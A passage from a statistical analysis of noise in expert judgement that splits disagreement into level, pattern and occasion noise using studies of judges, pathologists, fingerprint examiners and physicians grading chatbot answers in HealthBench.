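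The labels are also unreliable for this purpose. None of the 14 studies discussed noise in these terms, so the reviewers assigned the types themselves. They defined level noise as disagreement between doctors and pattern noise as inconsistency within one doctor. Under the usual definition, most pattern noise is disagreement between doctors, which the reviewers would count as level noise.

One of the studies describes level noise in the usual sense. Arthur Elstein and colleagues found that some critical care doctors ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case or how much they expected the patient to benefit, though the effect was modest. A study of brain aneurysms found that in at least a third of cases, 10 percent or more of the doctors chose the opposite treatment to the majority. The percentages do not show whether those doctors were cautious in general or were reacting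 to the particular patient.

The review probably missed most of the relevant research. It searched one database for "noise" or "random variability" together with "medical decision making", even though it argues that medicine usually studies noise under other names. Studies of inter-rater reliability often have several doctors judge the same scans or patients, and many could be used to estimate both level noise and pattern noise if the individual judgements were published.

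### How much of the claim survives

The evidence indicates that when professionals judge a varied set of cases on a numerical scale, their differing reactions to particular cases often create at least as much noise as their differences in severity. The 1981 prison terms are the best evidence, because pattern noise remains larger even if differences in severity are all proportional. The bail models and the reversals on appeal panels make it unlikely that the result is specific to one set of invented cases. The evidence does not support the broader claim that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise.

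"Usually" is a stronger claim than this, because it implies a representative sample of professions. Most of the good evidence comes from courts, and Kahneman and colleagues call their examples a limited selection. The figures for supervised time also show that level noise can exceed pattern noise, even among the judges whose prison terms support the claim.

An organisation therefore has to measure both level noise and pattern noise on the mix of cases its raters judge, because which is larger can differ between professions and even between kinds of case within one profession. Correcting for severity may leave most of the disagreement in place if the cases vary widely. It will remove more if the cases are all alike, because lasting differences of opinion will then appear mainly as differences in severity.

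## How much of the disagreement would recur if raters judged again

The 1981 judges sentenced each invented offender only once, so their sentences can't show how much of their pattern noise was lasting (stable pattern noise) and how much was passing (occasion noise). *Noise* holds that the lasting part is usually larger, and Kahneman told Nesterak that he was mainly interested in differences between people, not in noise within one person. But a rater whose judgements change from one occasion to the next will also differ from colleagues, so passing variation can account for much of the disagreement between people.

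### How a repeat study works

Investigators who ask raters to judge cases again usually wait weeks or months, shuffle the cases, hide the first judgements and do not tell raters which cases are repeats. In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, a researcher scored 60 chatbot answers about treatment to correct the jaw, then scored 20 of them again four weeks later, in a new random order and without seeing which chatbot had written each one.

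Two judgements of one case by the same rater differ only because of occasion noise, while judgements by two different raters differ because of every kind of noise. Comparing the two kinds of difference therefore gives the share of disagreement that is passing:

occasion noise² / system noise² = average squared difference within a rater / average squared difference between raters

In the opening worked example, the squared difference averaged 2 within a rater and 6 between raters, so occasion noise squared was a third of system noise squared. When raters choose categories, such as "benign" or "cancer", rates of disagreement replace the squared differences. If pathologists contradict themselves on 12 percent of cases and one another on 20 percent, occasion noise accounts for 60 percent of the disagreement between them. The other 40 percent is lasting, but the ratio does not show how much of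 it is severity and how much is stable pattern noise.

Raters' memory of their first answers distorts this estimate. Suppose raters contradict one another on 25 percent of cases, and contradict themselves on 20 percent of the cases they have forgotten. The true share of disagreement due to occasion noise is 80 percent. If they recognise a quarter of the cases and repeat their first answers, they will contradict themselves on only 15 percent of all cases, and the share will appear to be 60 percent. The investigator will then mistake some occasion noise for lasting differences of opinion.

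High self-agreement after a short gap is hard to interpret. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course that taught pathologists to score a protein in lung tumours. They scored 15 samples on the first day and again on the second, and 95.9 percent of the results matched at one cutoff and 91.4 percent at another. Some pathologists may have remembered their first answers, and all of them were still in the middle of the same training.

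A long gap between ratings can inflate the estimate of occasion noise, because raters may change their judgements after learning something or adopting new guidelines.

### Pathologists, fingerprint examiners and wine judges

Forty-nine pathologists from eight American states each interpreted slides from 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case, and did so again at least nine months later with the same slides. The hardest category was atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. Pathologists who had diagnosed atypia the first time gave the same diagnosis again only slightly more than half the time. The last column below is a new calculation from the published rates, using the ratio above.

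| Diagnosis | Agreement with own other reading | Agreement between pathologists | Occasion noise, share of system noise squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 73% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | 82% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 70% |

These shares are rough, and rounding alone could put the 73 percent anywhere from about 65 to 81. But all four are high, which leaves at most about 30 percent for severity and stable pattern noise together. The book's claim that stable pattern noise exceeds occasion noise appears to be wrong for this task.

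Fingerprint examiners show much the same pattern. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners compared prints of the kind left at crime scenes with prints from known people. About seven months after a first test, each examiner received 25 pairs from that test again, without knowing they were repeats. The examiners could decide that the prints came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that there was too little information to tell.

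For prints from different fingers, examiners contradicted themselves about 70 percent as often as they contradicted one another, so occasion noise again accounts for most of the disagreement. Of 645 repeated decisions on such pairs, 91 changed. Examiners went from excluding a match to reaching no conclusion in 44 cases and the other way in 47, so they do not appear to have become generally more cautious during the seven months.

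The changes were also concentrated in particular prints. Examiners first had to decide whether a crime-scene print was good enough to identify someone. At least three examiners saw each of 252 prints again. Examiners had originally been unanimous about 107 of these, and decisions changed on only three of the 107. Ulery and colleagues conclude that much of the inconsistency comes from forcing borderline cases into categories. A slight shift in an examiner's impression changes the category of a print near the boundary, but not of one that is clearly good or clearly useless. The case itself is ambiguous, as the view that disagreement carries information holds, but each examiner resolves the ambiguity differently from one day to the next.

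Within the first test, Ulery and colleagues also had examiners judge the quality of some prints twice, usually about a week apart. Examiners made the same decision 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.7 percent after seven months. Ulery and colleagues call the difference slight, but examiners contradicted themselves about a quarter less often after the short gap (7.8 percent against 10.3). They may have remembered their earlier decisions, or their standards may have drifted over the longer period. The two comparisons also used different prints.

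A repeat study can be much quicker if the cases are hard to recognise. At the California State Fair wine competition, the winemaker Robert Hodgson had judges taste the same wine three times, poured from the same bottle, in one sitting of about 30 wines. Only about one judge in ten kept all three scores within a single medal class. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

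### Signs of lasting differences in the 1981 sentences

The federal judges in Clancy and colleagues' study sentenced each defendant only once, so the study offers indirect evidence of whether their disagreements would recur. A judge who is always hard on robbers will give longer sentences than expected in all eight robbery cases, whereas a passing irritation will affect only one or two. If a judge reacts the same way to a fact across cases, that reaction is therefore probably lasting.

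For prison time, the judges' differing reactions to six facts account for 22.8 of the 34 points for all interactions, though some of the 22.8 must be due to chance. Reactions to the type of crime (11.7 points) and the criminal record (4.8) contributed most, followed by the sum of money (2.3), age and role (1.5 each) and the plea (1.0).

The rest of the interactions can be used to estimate how much. The six facts use six of the 15 independent comparisons among the cases. The following calculation is new and does not appear in the study:

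- The other nine comparisons account for 34 − 22.8 = 11.2 points, or 1.24 each.
- If chance contributes 1.24 points to every comparison, it contributes 6 × 1.24 = 7.5 points to the six facts.
- That leaves 22.8 − 7.5 = 15.3 points, or 45 percent of the interactions, as identifiable lasting differences.

Nearly all of the 15.3 points come from the type of crime and the criminal record. The same calculation for the other parts of the sentence gives quite different results.

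| Percentage points of total variance | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 34 | 44 | 58 |
| Reactions to the six facts | 22.8 | 24.9 | 46.3 |
| Expected from chance | 7.5 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Identifiable lasting differences | 15.3 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| Share of interactions | 45% | 28% | 66% |

The true lasting share is probably higher than 45 percent, because the calculation assumes that the nine remaining comparisons contain only chance. They also include judges' reactions to weapons, to membership of a criminal organisation and to particular combinations of facts, and some of these reactions surely last. On this reasoning, occasion noise makes up at most 55 percent of pattern noise in prison terms, and at most about 36 percent of system noise squared.

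Two other problems work in the opposite direction. Each judge sentenced all 16 offenders in one interview, so a temporary preoccupation would look like a lasting view. A judge who had just presided over an ugly robbery trial might have been hard on all eight robbers that day but not a month later. Also, if harsh judges lengthen all sentences by the same proportion, they add more years for robbery, which carries longer terms. By the previous section's rough method, this could account for about 5 of the 15.3 points, which would then be lasting differences in severity rather than stable pattern noise.

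Later in the interview, the judges rated how much each fact should affect a sentence. The ratings closely matched how much those facts had affected their own sentences, with some correlations above 0.9. Clancy and colleagues take this as evidence that the sentences were reliable. The match makes careless answers unlikely, but it cannot show that the judges would have held the same views a year later.

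Clancy and colleagues also suggest that their figures understate disparity because they did not measure how judges change over time. This is probably wrong. The judge's mood at the time already affected each sentence, so the disagreement they measured includes passing variation, even though they could not identify it.

Pharmacists seem to have lasting differences too. Berger, van der Linde and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, had 79 pharmacists from German hospitals score how much a colleague's intervention, such as correcting a dose, would affect the patient, the hospital's costs and its workflow. Each scored 20 cases, and 61 of the pharmacists scored the same cases again after two weeks. They agreed well with their own earlier scores, with an intraclass correlation between 0.63 and 0.74, but poorly with one another. Those with at least ten years' experience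 agreed with one another less than the whole group did, so inexperience does not explain the disagreement. Berger and colleagues point to differences in practice between hospitals.

Pharmacists' agreement with themselves was rated "good" and their agreement with each other "poor" partly because the study used different cutoffs. It counts self-agreement as good from 0.60 upwards, but agreement between pharmacists as poor below 0.67 on a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, so 0.65 would be good on the first scale but poor on the second. Some pharmacists may also have remembered their answers after only two weeks, which would have raised their self-agreement.

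### People who judged the same AI outputs twice

Most people who grade AI outputs grade each one only once. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, could not separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise in HealthBench because its raters had not judged the same output twice. Three studies from 2026 collected repeat judgements, but only on a small scale.

The longest gap between first and repeat judgements was three days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had themselves asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68 percent, while random choices would have matched in about half. Strong preferences recurred in 74 percent of pairs and slight ones in 59 percent. The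 researchers therefore tested their model only on strong preferences, although with so few pairs the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. We cannot tell from this study what share of the disagreement between raters is temporary, because only one person judged each pair.

Experts were also inconsistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five researchers graded 30 answers from an AI system that helps chemists design and make molecules. They used four criteria, such as completeness and relevance, and five of the answers appeared twice. On the repeated answers, the researchers gave the same mark 82 percent of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69 within a researcher and 0.59 between researchers. One minus kappa is disagreement as a fraction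 of what chance would produce. It was 0.31 within a researcher and 0.41 between researchers, so passing disagreement was roughly 76 percent of the total.

That figure is close to those for pathologists and fingerprint examiners, but it rests on only five repeated answers. It also combines criteria with very different results. On whether the system had stayed within its intended scope, one researcher marked one of the 30 answers as falling short and another marked 13. A gap that wide suggests that they interpreted the criterion differently, and it would probably remain if they judged the answers again.

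Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found much steadier judgements, though of similarity, not quality. Eight people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how alike two AI responses were. Each rated three pairs again after at least 12 other items, with the two responses swapped. For overall similarity, 16 of the 24 repeat ratings matched the first and the other eight differed by one point, so the average squared difference was 0.33. Different people's ratings were at least two points apart in 21.9 percent of comparisons, so their average squared difference was at least 0.219 × 4, or 0.88. Squared occasion noise was therefore at most about 38 percent of squared system noise.

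That limit may be too low, because the raters saw the repeats in the same session, when they could remember their answers and were in the same mood. But the true figure could be as high as the 76 percent for the chemistry researchers only if memory hid a great deal of inconsistency. The share of disagreement that would not recur probably differs between grading tasks, as it does between reading breast biopsies and setting prison terms.

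### What a second reading can fix

Averaging two judgements from one rater reduces noise less than averaging one judgement from each of two raters, and the estimates from the opening worked example show by how much.

| Noise squared | Severity | Stable pattern | Occasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Same rater twice | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Two raters, once each | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

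The total cannot fall below 2.00 however often one rater repeats the judgement, so a second rater is the better choice when raters are equally good and equally available. The advantage is smaller when occasion noise makes up more of the total. For atypia, where its share is about 82 percent, a second reading by the same pathologist would remove about 41 percent of the squared noise, compared with 50 percent for a colleague's reading. A hospital with only one specialist could therefore get most of the benefit by having that specialist read twice. For the 1981 prison terms, a second sentence from the same judge would remove at most 18 percent.

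In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler measured the benefit of averaging two guesses from the same person. They asked people to guess facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what a second person's guess would have added when the second guess was immediate, and about a third after three weeks, presumably because people had forgotten their first answer and had to think again. A second reading should therefore come after a delay, with the first answer out of sight.

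Ulery and colleagues compared how well the same examiner and a different examiner catch a serious error, wrongly deciding that two prints from the same finger came from different people. When examiners unknowingly saw 226 of their own errors again, they repeated 68 of them, so they caught 70 percent. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have caught 81 percent. The examiners originally made this error on 8.8 percent of the matching pairs they compared. If every decision that two prints came from different people were checked again, the rate of confirmed errors would be 2.7 percent with the same examiner and 1.7 percent with a different one. A different examiner does better largely because some examiners make this error much more often than others, so one chosen at random is likely to be more accurate than the one who made it.

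Second readings take time, so graders could help choose which cases get one by flagging those they find difficult. Examiners repeated 92 percent of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69 percent of those they had rated as difficult. Flagging would therefore direct second readings to many of the unstable judgements. It would miss some errors, because examiners' difficulty ratings did not predict whether a false exclusion would recur.

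Adding a middle category can keep raters from completely reversing a decision, but it also creates a second boundary where borderline cases can change category. The fingerprint examiners could describe a crime-scene print as good enough to rule a person out but not to identify one. They repeated only 55 percent of these intermediate decisions, compared with 85 percent of decisions that a print was useless and 93 percent of decisions that it was good enough for identification. They switched between useless and good enough for identification, in either direction, only 1 percent of the time.

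Reducing stable pattern noise requires other raters or clearer criteria. After the first round, Berger and colleagues showed 27 of the pharmacists a training video with worked examples, then gave them 20 new cases. Agreement improved on the effect on patients but fell on costs and workflow. The participants were volunteers and the cases had changed, so this is weak evidence about training in general. But it suggests that an organisation should measure agreement again after rewriting its criteria instead of assuming that the new criteria worked.

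Choosing the most self-consistent raters would not solve the problem either, since two graders with opposite views can each give the same grades every time.

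## Physicians grading chatbot answers in HealthBench

HealthBench has tens of thousands of judgements by physicians. None are repeats, but there are enough to estimate how much of the physicians' disagreement comes from some grading more severely than others.

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well chatbots answer health questions. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation. Each test item is a conversation that ends with a user's message, with a list of written criteria worth positive or negative points. A machine grader marks whether the chatbot's response meets each criterion. The response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

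The benchmark's developers collected marks from physicians to check the machine grader, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these marks. The data set has 60,896 marks by 186 physicians, an average of about 327 each. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria. Of these cases, 94.1 percent had two graders and the rest had three to five. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time and disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

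Each of the 34 criteria applies to many conversations, but most HealthBench criteria apply to only one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 85 percent were specific to one conversation. The physicians' marks do not show how much they would disagree about criteria of that kind.

### The published decomposition

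Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model in which each mark depends on the physician, the criterion and a residual.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so the criterion component is not noise. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the physician component as level noise and the residual as pattern noise, including occasion noise. On this reading, the square of pattern noise is more than 30 times the square of level noise.

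The estimate for level noise is plausible. A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so a physician one standard deviation harsher than average would mark about 69 percent of criteria as met instead of 76 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians as outliers, but removing those physicians' marks reduced the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Even the physicians' 2.4 percent share of the variance may be slightly too high, because physicians graded different cases and some may have graded weaker responses. When Borgohain and Mariathas added the theme of the conversation to the model, that share fell to 1.8 percent.

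The interpretation of the residual is less convincing, because the model has no term for the individual response. Suppose two physicians grade ten responses on one criterion, and each decides that eight meet it. If they reject the same two responses, there is no noise, but if they reject two entirely different ones, they disagree on four. The averages for each physician and for the criterion are the same in both cases, so a model with terms only for physicians and criteria leaves the same residual. The 81.8 percent therefore includes real differences in quality between responses.

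### Separating noise from differences in quality

The rate at which pairs of physicians disagree makes it possible to separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas report this rate, 0.220, but do not use it to correct the residual, so the calculation below is new.

1. Count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. The squared difference between two physicians' marks is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so its average is the share of pairs that disagree, 0.220.
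2. Each difference contains the noise of two marks. Half of 0.220, or 0.110, is therefore the variance of individual marks on the same case, which is system noise squared.
3. Subtracting the physician component leaves 0.110 − 0.0043 = 0.1057 for pattern noise squared, including occasion noise.
4. The total variance is 0.1807, so pattern noise accounts for 0.1057 / 0.1807, or about 58 percent of it.
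5. Level noise squared as a share of system noise squared is 0.0043 / 0.110, or about 4 percent.

| Source | Variance | Share of total | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | |
| Differences between responses on the same criterion | 0.0421 | 23.3% | |
| Level noise | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 4% |
| Pattern noise, including occasion noise | 0.1057 | 58.5% | 96% |

Pattern noise squared is still about 25 times level noise squared, but its share falls from 81.8 to about 58 percent. This is because more than a quarter of the residual consists of differences between responses on which physicians would agree on average. These shares could be off by a percentage point or two, since the 0.220 comes from a model that weights cases and criteria slightly differently from a simple average.

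The correction also changes how to interpret another result. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether HealthBench's labels for cases, such as the theme of the conversation, could explain the residual, and found that they reduced it by only 0.12 percent. But these labels are the same for both physicians who grade a case, so they cannot explain why the physicians' marks differ. They could at most have explained the 28 percent of the residual that reflects differences between responses.

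### Physicians who are strict on particular criteria

Some physicians may be strict about whether a response asks for missing information but lenient about whether it is complete. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for this pattern by adding a term to their model for each pairing of physician and criterion. Half of the variance previously attributed to criteria moved to the new term, and the residual stayed the same.

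This result is odd because adding the term should have reduced the residual. If physicians differ in how strictly they apply a criterion, they will disagree about the same case, and a model that ignores this should leave most of the disagreement in the residual.

A likely explanation is that the model estimated separate criterion effects for each physician instead of one set for everybody. The criterion component would then already have included each physician's strictness. The added term would have duplicated it, so the software would have had no basis for dividing the variance between the two. *Variance Component Analysis*, a guide to the common statistics package statsmodels, notes that groups in the package are always nested unless the analyst treats all the data as one group. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that a fully crossed model would have been more appropriate but was hard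 to compute. They do not name their software, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

If it is correct, the 15.8 percent attributed to criteria mixes the difficulty of the criteria with the strictness of individual physicians, in unknown proportions. The estimate of 58 percent for pattern noise would not change, because it depends only on the total variance and how often pairs of physicians disagree. But the proportions matter for choosing a remedy, because an analyst can correct for a physician's strictness on a criterion but not for a reaction to a single response.

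### What yes-or-no marks hide

Yes-or-no marks make differences in severity between physicians look smaller than they are. A strict physician and a lenient one give different marks only on borderline responses, where the difference is mistaken for pattern noise, as it was for the two judges who imprisoned different numbers of offenders.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose physicians' impressions of how well a response meets the criterion are normally distributed, and each physician marks the criterion as met if their impression is above a fixed cutoff.

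- Two physicians' marks on the same case have a correlation of about 0.38. Under these assumptions, their impressions have a correlation of about 0.60, so the other 40 percent of the variance in impressions is noise.
- One physician's marks on two unrelated cases have a correlation of 0.024, which is the physician share of the variance. The corresponding correlation between impressions is about 0.046.
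- Severity therefore accounts for 0.046 / 0.40, or about 12 percent of the noise in the impressions.

This is three times its 4 percent share of the noise in the marks. Pattern noise is still far larger, but severity would probably matter more than it does in HealthBench if a developer switched from yes-or-no marks to a graded scale.

Agreement statistics can also be misleadingly low when nearly every response gets the same mark. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters judged simulated consultations on 14 graded items and seven yes-or-no items. The median intraclass correlation for consultations was 0.45 on the graded items and 0.19 on the yes-or-no items. Pairs of raters agreed 83 to 100 percent of the time on whether the follow-up was appropriate, but the intraclass correlation was 0.33. Several of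 the yes-or-no items had almost no "no" answers. The graded and yes-or-no items also covered different subjects, so the format may not explain the whole difference between their correlations.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the yes-or-no format may also explain why their 2.4 percent is so much lower than the 0.43 that Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, report for clinicians who used a graded scale. But only the 0.43 is a measure of agreement. Bedi and colleagues also standardised each clinician's ratings first, which removed severity, and their figure applies to the average of two clinicians. The equivalent for HealthBench, calculated from the components above, is:

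0.0707 / (0.0707 + 0.1057 / 2) = 0.57

Here 0.0707 is the variance between cases, which combines the criterion component with the differences between responses. The result is higher than 0.43, so it gives no reason to think that the yes-or-no format reduced agreement. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases.

### What predicts disagreement

Missing information is the best predictor of disagreement between physicians that Borgohain and Mariathas found. For 711 of the prompts, a separate group of physicians had agreed on what kind of uncertainty was involved. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, such as when a user asks about a dose for a child without giving the child's weight. Uncertainty is irreducible when the medical evidence does not settle the question.

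| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a dispute in each group with the odds when there is no uncertainty. The odds are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 with reducible uncertainty and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 with none. In a second set of labels, physicians similarly disagreed more often when the prompt lacked enough context (35.3 percent of cases) than when it had enough (25.8 percent).

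Borgohain and Mariathas regard this as a fairly clean causal test, because the uncertainty labels did not come from the physicians' marks. But the comparison does not adjust for the criterion. Part of the gap could arise because it is hard to judge whether a response asked for missing information, if physicians applied that criterion more often to prompts with information missing. The criteria differ enough for this to matter. They account for 3.9 percent of the variance in whether a case is disputed, so the share of disputed cases varies between criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Of the benchmark's seven themes, the one about seeking context also had the most disagreement, at 30.0 percent.

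Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity had no apparent effect on disagreement. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so the true share of disputed cases could be about 11 to 16 percent, but a large increase is unlikely. One possible reason is that a criterion can be whether the response admits that the evidence is unsettled, and two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that it does.

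Physicians also disagreed more about responses of borderline quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of marks that were "met". Physicians disagreed on only 1.9 percent of cases where this share was above 94 percent. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two physicians who both mark a criterion as met necessarily agree. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case being predicted, the variation explained by quality fell from 8.3 to 3.0 percent. They conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses, but the published rates support this more strongly for good responses. Physicians still disagreed on 38.5 percent of cases in the lowest group, where less than half of the marks were "met".

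Medical specialty made little difference to how often physicians disagreed. A language model sorted the prompts into 26 specialties, and the share of disputed cases was 20.8 percent in family medicine, 24.1 percent in emergency medicine and 25.0 percent in ophthalmology. The specialties differed overall, but none of 300 pairwise comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Physicians also disagreed no less when they graded cases in their own specialty, but this finding is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded.

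Physicians disagreed more when a criterion required a value judgement than when it concerned a fact or a procedure, but the wording and length of the criteria together explained only 1.2 percent of the variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas also could not predict disputes from the text. They measured success by the probability that a predictor ranks a random disputed case above a random undisputed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Simple features such as response length and the wording of the criterion reached 0.58. Text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, reached only 0.485. A developer therefore cannot use these methods to pick out the cases that need extra graders. The text may still be relevant, because an embedding of a whole conversation may not capture the one missing detail that divides two physicians.

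### Whether the ceiling on agreement is structural

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the ceiling on agreement in medical AI evaluation is "largely structural". They mean that most of the disagreement would remain even with better criteria, better prompts and specialist graders. They also argue that disagreement among physicians limits how well any machine grader can match them.

HealthBench measures that match with macro F1, the average of one score for "met" marks and one for "not met" marks. GPT-4.1, the language model HealthBench uses as its grader, scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got almost the same result, 0.707, on a sample of 3,000 cases. From the figures above, the expected score for one physician against another is 0.69. Two physicians would both mark a criterion as not met in 12 percent of cases (0.23 − 0.11) and as met in 66 percent (0.77 − 0.11), so the two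 scores to average are 0.12 / 0.23 = 0.52 for "not met" and 0.66 / 0.77 = 0.86 for "met".

GPT-4.1 therefore matches physicians about as well as they match one another, which supports the argument that their disagreement lowers the score. But a machine grader could score above 0.69, because one that always predicted the majority view among physicians would agree with individual physicians more often than a randomly chosen colleague would.

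The main evidence for a structural ceiling is that missing information and borderline quality each explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas say this leaves about 97 percent unexplained. These percentages understate the importance of the known causes because, with only two graders per case, chance strongly affects which cases count as disputed. Even if physicians are evenly divided about a response, two chosen at random will agree half the time.

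The most predictable situation in which 22 percent of pairs disagree would be one where physicians are evenly divided on 44 percent of cases and unanimous on the rest. Someone who knew exactly which cases were which could still explain only 36 percent of the variation in whether two graders disagree:

0.22 × (0.50 − 0.22) / (0.22 × 0.78) = 0.36

At least 64 percent therefore depends on which two physicians happened to grade the case, and no feature of the case could predict it. The 3 percent is out of a possible 36 percent, not 100.

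A factor that explains little of the variation can still have a large practical effect. If physicians had disagreed on only 13.2 percent of the cases with reducible uncertainty, as they did when there was no uncertainty, disputes among the 8,526 labelled cases would have dropped by 31 percent, from about 1,640 to 1,130. This assumes that missing information causes the whole difference, which is doubtful because the criteria also differed in ways that were not controlled for. But even half that reduction would be useful to a test designer, who could achieve it by adding a few facts to the prompts.

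Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20 to 40 percent of the residual, citing pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice. But if occasion noise made up the same share of system noise in HealthBench as it did among those pathologists, it would account for about 52 to 61 percent of the residual. Grading a chatbot's answer is a different task from reading a biopsy, so only having physicians grade the same answers twice could show which estimate is closer.

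Disagreement between individual physicians also does not limit how reliable a panel can be, because a developer can pay for more marks and average them. Differences between cases account for 39% of the variance in a single physician's marks, and would account for 76% of the variance in the average of five physicians' marks.

Other medical benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether better criteria would help graders agree. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, with criteria specific to each conversation. Specialists revised the criteria, and two other physicians reviewed them, approving 93.6 percent without changes. When the same two physicians graded chatbot responses with these criteria, they still disagreed on 24.4 percent of marks, slightly more than the physicians in HealthBench.

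Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their physicians divided each expected answer into small criteria that graders could judge separately, and linked every medical claim to a passage in a published source. Three other physicians then each made 1,296 judgements of one language model's responses. On average, each physician agreed 92.3 percent of the time with a reference based on the other two, whose disagreements a fourth physician settled. This figure overstates agreement between pairs of physicians, because the reference is more reliable than one physician's judgement. If the physicians' errors were independent and equally common, two of them would disagree on about 12 percent of judgements, roughly half the rate in HealthBench.

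Physicians in that study also agreed most on whether a calculation was correct and least on whether the response had applied the evidence properly to the patient. HealthBench's general criteria may involve more judgements of the second kind. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where physicians judged only whether answers were correct, pairs of physicians disagreed on about 16 percent of answers. These studies differ in their cases, physicians and languages, so none of them isolates the effect of the criteria.

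Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model reword the five HealthBench criteria on which a panel of machine graders disagreed most. The new wording did not improve the panel's agreement with the physicians' majority view, and may have made it slightly worse. This is only weak evidence about whether clearer wording would help physicians agree, because the physicians had graded with the original wording. Han and Kim also excluded ties, which removed nearly all the disputed cases because most cases have two graders. A direct test would have physicians grade the same responses with the old and new criteria, or with and without the missing information.

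## Other expert panels and the machine graders measured against them

In HealthBench, differences in severity made up only about 4 percent of the noise in the physicians' marks. Few other panels have published enough data to repeat that calculation, but a panel of six people labelling commonsense questions gives a similar result. In the largest crossed study of machine graders, however, differences in severity account for about half of the noise.

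### Six people labelling commonsense questions

Kejriwal and colleagues audited the human labels behind tests of commonsense reasoning, which ask questions such as whether hikers might carry a water bottle on a day hike. The six raters were three doctoral students and three of the researchers. For each of four everyday situations, they labelled between 224 and 340 possible answers, once as true or false and once on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then reduced the scale ratings to yes or no. Nearly all the raters labelled every answer, so the design is crossed and can separate level noise from pattern noise.

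What Kejriwal and colleagues call pattern noise is not the rater-by-case interaction, but their residual is. It looks small in their results because it is a variance listed beside standard deviations. For the questions about a holiday abroad, in the true-or-false format, level noise is 0.0462 and the residual is 0.0633. Level noise squared is therefore 0.0021, and its share of the noise is 0.0021 / (0.0021 + 0.0633), or 3 percent. The same calculation, which is new, gives these shares for all eight data sets:

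| Situation | Level noise, true or false | Level noise, scale from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday abroad | 3% | 2% |
| Camping | 1% | 6% |
| Bad weather | 4% | 36% |
| Dental cleaning | 1% | 6% |

In seven of the eight, pattern noise is at least 94 percent of the noise, much as in HealthBench. The amount of disagreement is also similar, as these figures imply that two of the six raters would label roughly 15 to 19 percent of cases differently, compared with 22 percent for the physicians. The same cautions apply, because the labels were yes or no and nobody labelled a case twice in the same format.

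The 36 percent may come from how the researchers converted the scale. They counted "not sure" as a no, so a rater who often chose it would look severe.

Kejriwal and colleagues also paid 244 online workers to judge whether 2,000 sentences were plausible, with five workers per sentence. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and two dissented on 254. Two workers judging the same sentence therefore disagreed about 18 percent of the time. Level noise fell as the researchers excluded workers who had labelled few sentences, eventually to below 0.05.

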